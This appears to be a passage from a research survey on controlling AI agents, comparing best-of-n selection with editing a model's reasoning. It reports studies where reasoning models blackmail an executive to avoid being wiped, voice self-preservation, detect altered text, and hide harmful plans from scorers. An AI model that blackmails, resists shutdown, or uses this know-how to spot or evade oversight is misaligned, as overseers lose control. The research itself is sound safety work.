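*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to best-of-n for safety. Before acting, the agent's model writes a few safety constraints for the task and proposes several actions. The program combines the best proposals and rewrites the worst, and GPT-4o then chooses from the whole set. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops. The tests used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, so mistakes have no real consequences. Unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0% of runs with GPT-4, and from 33.1% to 6.3% with Llama-3.1-405B, while average helpfulness changed little. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, since another table gives 0.7% for GPT-4 with the same method.

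A separate test varied the number of initial proposals.

| Initial proposals | Unsafe runs | Helpfulness | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 18.8% | 6.71 | 4.6 | 2.6 s |
| 1 | 8.6% | 6.36 | 8.2 | 4.5 s |
| 3 | 4.4% | 6.52 | 24.4 | 9.3 s |
| 5 | 4.3% | 6.73 | 34.5 | 12.5 s |

More than two thirds of the reduction occurred with only one initial proposal, so most of it probably came from the written constraints and the option to stop. Going from one proposal to three halved the remaining rate but tripled the number of calls, and going from three to five barely lowered the rate further. Because the program also rewrites proposals, the test doesn't show how much selection alone would achieve. Language models both chose the actions and judged the results, so the choices and judgments may share mistakes.

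### When there is no safe action

Selection works only if at least one candidate is acceptable, and agents act unsafely more often when there is no safe way to do the task. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tested 20 models, frontier models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40% when there wasn't. The candidates should therefore always include stopping or asking the user, even if the model proposes neither. *Safety Game* (2025) does this by adding a safe fallback to a fixed set of candidates and limiting how much riskier than the fallback the chosen candidate can be.

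A chat model can nearly always refuse safely, but stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also do damage. If the agent has shut down a database to move its files to a larger disk, stopping leaves the database offline. A control program therefore needs to check whether to stop the agent before the shutdown, because afterwards the safest action may be to restart the database first.

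## Does choosing among samples work better than editing the text?

When a program finds a bad step in a model's reasoning, it can *edit* the text by inserting, replacing or deleting sentences, and let the model continue from the edited version. It can also *select*, which means going back to a point before the bad step, regenerating the text several times, and keeping a continuation that has the wanted property. Editing takes almost no computation, while selection takes more the rarer the property is.

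A sentence affects the model in the same way whether a person typed it or the model sampled it, so selection and editing differ only in which sentences they produce. Selection chooses among sentences the model would write at that point, while an editor can insert one that the model would almost never write there.

Two claims favour choosing among samples over editing. The first is that on-policy text, which the model generated itself, changes its behaviour more reliably than edited text. The second is that selection works better against a model that would get around an edit, either because the unwanted idea keeps returning or because the model recognises that someone has altered its text. Experiments have tested the first claim directly, but the second rests mostly on argument.

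### Inserting sentences into a plan for blackmail

Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in the blackmail scenario described earlier and in a related one about whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and reads that the new technology chief will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers studied four open reasoning models (two from Qwen, one from DeepSeek and a Llama model modified by Nvidia) and collected 20 runs ending in blackmail from each.

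They then inserted sentences that might deter the model at the five points in each run that most affected the ending. Each sentence suggested an alternative, mentioned consequences, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, called for a pause or questioned the approach. Some were written by hand, some came from other models' reasoning, and some came from a different run of the same model. To test selection instead, the researchers sampled a batch of next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those close in meaning to the intended one.

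The edits had effects near zero. The selected sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. Inserting the sentences at random points produced a similar pattern.

Sentences from the same model's other runs matched its style but still had little effect, so style alone cannot explain the difference. How well a sentence fits the preceding thought may matter more. In one example, the model had just guessed that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and the selected sentence called that idea speculative, whereas a typical edit, "But I'm not sure", could follow almost any thought.

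The researchers also labelled the model's immediate reaction, using the 128 characters before and after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect / plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect / plan shift |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% |
| Selected | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% |

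Selection has a much smaller advantage over editing when measured by how often the model changes its plan. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored selected sentences less than half as often as edits, but it changed its plan only slightly more often. A changed plan is also not necessarily safer. After one handwritten question about whether its approach was right, the model stopped thinking about the passcode and considered exposing the executive's behaviour to get him removed. The same selected sentence at the same point could also change the plan in one continuation but not in another. The rate of harmful endings over many continuations is therefore a better measure, and selection did far better on it.

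In one test, an AI agent wrote the edits and could use the model's token probabilities to choose likely wording. Its sentences still had less effect than the selected ones, so high probability alone is not enough. On mathematics problems, selection had no clear advantage. The model ignored 32.3% of selected sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and it changed its approach after 55.1% of selected sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

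Selection's advantage in the blackmail test may also come partly from where the sentences are added. Selection can add a sentence expressing doubt only where the model sometimes writes one, and at those points the model may not yet have settled on a plan. An edit can go anywhere, including after the model has settled on one. Comparing the methods only at points where selection finds a good match would separate the effect of position from the effect of wording.

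### Ideas that return after removal

Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a *resilience* score:

1. Regenerate the reasoning from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to the target in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add 1 to the score, make the new sentence the target and return to step 1.
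4. Otherwise, stop.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Planning statements, such as a decision to threaten the executive by email, were harder to remove.

The researchers then compared the endings of runs in which an idea never came back with those of runs that contained it. Removing a self-preservation statement changed the distribution of endings by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as moving a 50% chance of blackmail by two to four percentage points. Removing a planning statement had a larger effect. Adding self-preservation statements also had almost no effect, even when the researchers selected them from the model's own output. A control that favoured runs without self-preservation statements would therefore make the reasoning look safer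 but leave blackmail about as common.

Suppose a program deletes a plan from a model's output, and the plan returns in 70% of continuations. Selecting a harmless next sentence can also fail, because the plan may return later. Drawing complete continuations until one lacks the plan takes 3.3 draws on average, and it removes the plan every time if the scorer recognises it in any wording. Sequential Monte Carlo could drop a trajectory as soon as the plan reappears, but repeatedly copying the surviving trajectories leaves fewer independent openings to fall back on.

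Selection removes a recurring idea better than editing does when it chooses among whole continuations. An editor can also delete the idea each time it returns, but it has to monitor the entire run, and each deletion leaves a gap that was not in the model's output.

### Edits that change behaviour

Edits sometimes have a strong effect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, play a simple grid game in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They took the description of one position and attached reasoning that the model had written for another position, where it had chosen a different move. When they then made the model choose immediately, it gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the described position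 only 0.13 to 0.17.

The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence, a remark that, on checking the grid again, the correct move was the model's current second choice. This changed the preference every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference only 9.6% of the time.

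In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the names of objects had a strong effect in a simulated robot. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". The robot's model, DeepThinkVLA, receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short chain of reasoning, and then produces ten movements.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
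|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Replaced with correct reasoning | 59.3% |

Replacing the model's reasoning with correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost because of the wrong instruction. The researchers had predicted a remaining gap of 5 to 15 points, but it was 38. The same model had produced the replacement text from the correct instruction and the current image, so it fitted the situation well. The program replaced the reasoning before every set of ten movements, so the model had no time to return to its own version. In an earlier robot study by Zawalski and co-authors, reasoning rewritten from human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

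Models that can keep reasoning after an edit usually recover from it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They altered each model's reasoning at five points, for example by adding a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, the majority of eight continuations were still correct for nearly all the problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

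Recovery typically began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning express doubt, but the share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also took more computation. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the remaining reasoning by 53 to 665%, depending on the model.

Paraphrasing all the reasoning so far, without changing its meaning, reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrase removed much of the expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Only about 8% of their later sentences expressed doubt, and several models finished in less than half the usual length. An edit can therefore change behaviour even when no part of it looks wrong.

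### Length, fit and time to recover

The effective edits differ from the ineffective ones in several ways at once.

| Source | Edit | What the model does next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | One general sentence | Keeps reasoning | Little change in blackmail |
| von Recum and colleagues | One wrong or irrelevant step | Keeps reasoning | Nearly full recovery |
| Okcu and colleagues | One sentence naming a move | Answers at once | Preferred move changes in 62.5 to 100% of cases |
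| Okcu and colleagues | Reasoning from another position | Answers at once | New move gets a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Trinh and colleagues | All the reasoning, repeatedly | Acts at once | Recovers over half of the lost success |

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because one sentence was enough in the grid game. A long transplant also doesn't always have much effect. Von Recum and colleagues let the strong model QwQ-32B continue altered reasoning from a much weaker model, starting 30% of the way through. It still solved 97.1% of the problems, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own altered reasoning.

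How long the model has to recover after an edit seems to matter more. In the grid game, the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, so a change measured immediately after an edit might not have lasted. The sentence that worked also named a particular move, whereas the deterrent sentences in the blackmail test mostly raised a general doubt without specifying what to do next.

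Long transplants can work even when the model keeps reasoning, if they fit the task. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose runs in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the beginning of its reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The model then chose the wrong answer more often, and the effect usually grew gradually as they moved more sentences. The moved text was off-policy under their definition because it came from another context, but it was fluent reasoning by the same model about the same question. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because the last sentences of such a run nearly state the answer.

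None of these experiments varied length, fit and time to recover separately, so their relative importance is unknown. For a safety control, the comparison suggests that an edit is most likely to work when it comes just before an action and gives a specific alternative. A general warning in the middle of a long chain of reasoning is more likely to lose its effect.

### When the model never finds the right step

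Selection depends on the model sometimes producing the kind of output the program selects for. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison on 334 math problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The same model compared one of its failed solutions with a correct reference solution, located the first error and wrote one replacement step. The researchers then let it continue from different starting points.

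| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Correct steps before the error | 31 |
| Correct steps, then a replacement step written without the reference | 47 |
| Correct steps, then a replacement step written with the reference | 80 |
| Correct steps, then a larger model's replacement step, with the reference | 101 |

Going back to just before the error and regenerating was no better than starting again. The replacement step more than doubled the number of problems solved, and raised the average success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%. (The lower rate must rest on a different count from the table, because 31 successes among 32 continuations of each problem would already be 0.29%.)

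This edit was short, and the model kept reasoning afterwards. It succeeded where the deterrent sentences had failed, probably because it corrected a specific error and matched the surrounding text. The original model also assigned higher probability to solutions built this way than to human-written ones. But most of the benefit came from the reference solution, which gave the editor information the model lacked. A safety control can use an edit like this only if someone already knows what a harmless plan would look like.

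Even with the best replacement step, more than 97% of continuations failed. A program can therefore combine the two methods by editing the text to make good continuations less rare, then sampling several and selecting a good one. The harm scorer would then score text from a different distribution, and the earlier guarantees would be relative to the edited model rather than the original.

### Do models notice altered text?

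A model that recognised an edit could ignore it, or behave well only while it suspected interference. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested how 19 open models react when a program edits their answers as they write. Whenever a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". In every case, the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) of the next few tokens rose, by 0.06 to 0.54, so a typical token became 1.06 to 1.7 times less probable.

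Depending on the model, 1 to 46% of answers included a remark that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all answers mentioned that a word had been replaced. When a model commented on the odd word, it usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of its own or a mistake in the question. An odd word makes any text harder to continue, whoever inserted it, so the rise in surprisal does not show that the models detected interference.

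Asking open models directly whether their reasoning has been changed helps only a little. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models' judgements were usually only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers deleted half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without a warning, accuracy was at chance. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to other models', so they seem to rely on general signs that something is odd.

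When the researchers told the models that one step had been changed and asked which one, the models' success depended heavily on the type of edit. On one set of questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5% of the time. They almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step had been deleted.

Some models can compare a text with what they were going to write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes experiments where Llama-3.1-70B stored its intended topic in its activations while reading the user's prompt. If someone else then wrote the start of its answer on a different topic, the model could report the insertion. Replacing the stored activations with ones that matched the inserted text suppressed the report. An artificial mismatch made the model report an insertion that had not happened.

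The strongest evidence about commercial models comes from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the other answer and measured *detection*, which means that the model, when asked, says the text was not its own, and *resistance*, which means that it goes back to its usual answer.

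When text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions and never flagged unaltered text, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions. In about half of those cases it still attributed the inserted text to itself, so a model can undo an edit without recognising it as one.

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models detect it more often but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Better imitation of a model's style may therefore hide an edit without making the model less likely to resist it. Arguing against the model's usual preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32, depending on the model, and safety controls most often need edits that oppose what the model would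 normally do.

These figures depend on how the researchers asked. With the most effective prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. When asked only to continue a conversation, models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier reply. Some apparent detection came from accidental clues, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software added. Newer models may be better at detecting edits, and a model could also use evidence of an edit without mentioning it.

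### How much evidence does selection leave?

The argument that selection is harder to notice than editing follows from the cap derived earlier. Best-of-n makes no text more than n times as probable, so seeing the text can multiply the odds that selection took place by at most n. If a model initially assigns a 1% probability to a program selecting its text, reading a passage chosen from 16 samples can justify raising that to at most 14%. A rejection filter that passes 98% of outputs multiplies the odds by at most 1.02.

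The evidence left by an edit has no such limit. If each of the 15 tokens in a handwritten sentence is ten times as probable for its human author as for the model, the whole sentence is 10¹⁵ times as probable for the author. With a careful imitation, the ratio might be only 1.1 per token, or about 4 for the whole sentence. A well-written edit can therefore leave as little evidence as selection does, but it isn't guaranteed to.

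The guarantee for selection also weakens when a program selects at every step, because the factors for each step multiply. A model that read the whole trajectory could in principle notice the selection. A model might also recognise a selected text as unusual for the same reason it recognises an edit. If it compares the text with a stored intention, as Llama-3.1-70B did, a rare sentence that it generated itself could look foreign. The studies above tested only inserted, deleted or replaced text, so how well models can recognise selection is untested.

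The bound covers only what the model can infer from the selected text. It doesn't cover other signs of the selection process that an agent might see, such as a message explaining why the program rejected its last action.

### What selection leaves in place

Selection leaves little evidence, but it does not change what the model is trying to do. The next candidates come from the same model, so an agent that looks for ways to leak a file will keep proposing them whenever it can. To prevent a leak, selection has to catch every such proposal, or at least one step that the leak requires.

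An influence on the model's decisions may also be invisible in any single run. In the experiment with hints, the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. The hint acted through many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B judged résumés that were identical apart from the candidate's name. The name changed how often the model made particular remarks, such as that a candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on its decisions, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Each remark can look reasonable, so a scorer that reads one run at a time has little basis for flagging the influence. Detecting it requires comparing many runs with different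 names.

Selection can make unstated harm more common, as with the overlooked harms described earlier. Rejecting runs whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan raises the share of the remaining runs that hide one. Best-of-n can raise that share much further if the scorer rates runs that hide a harmful plan as more careful.
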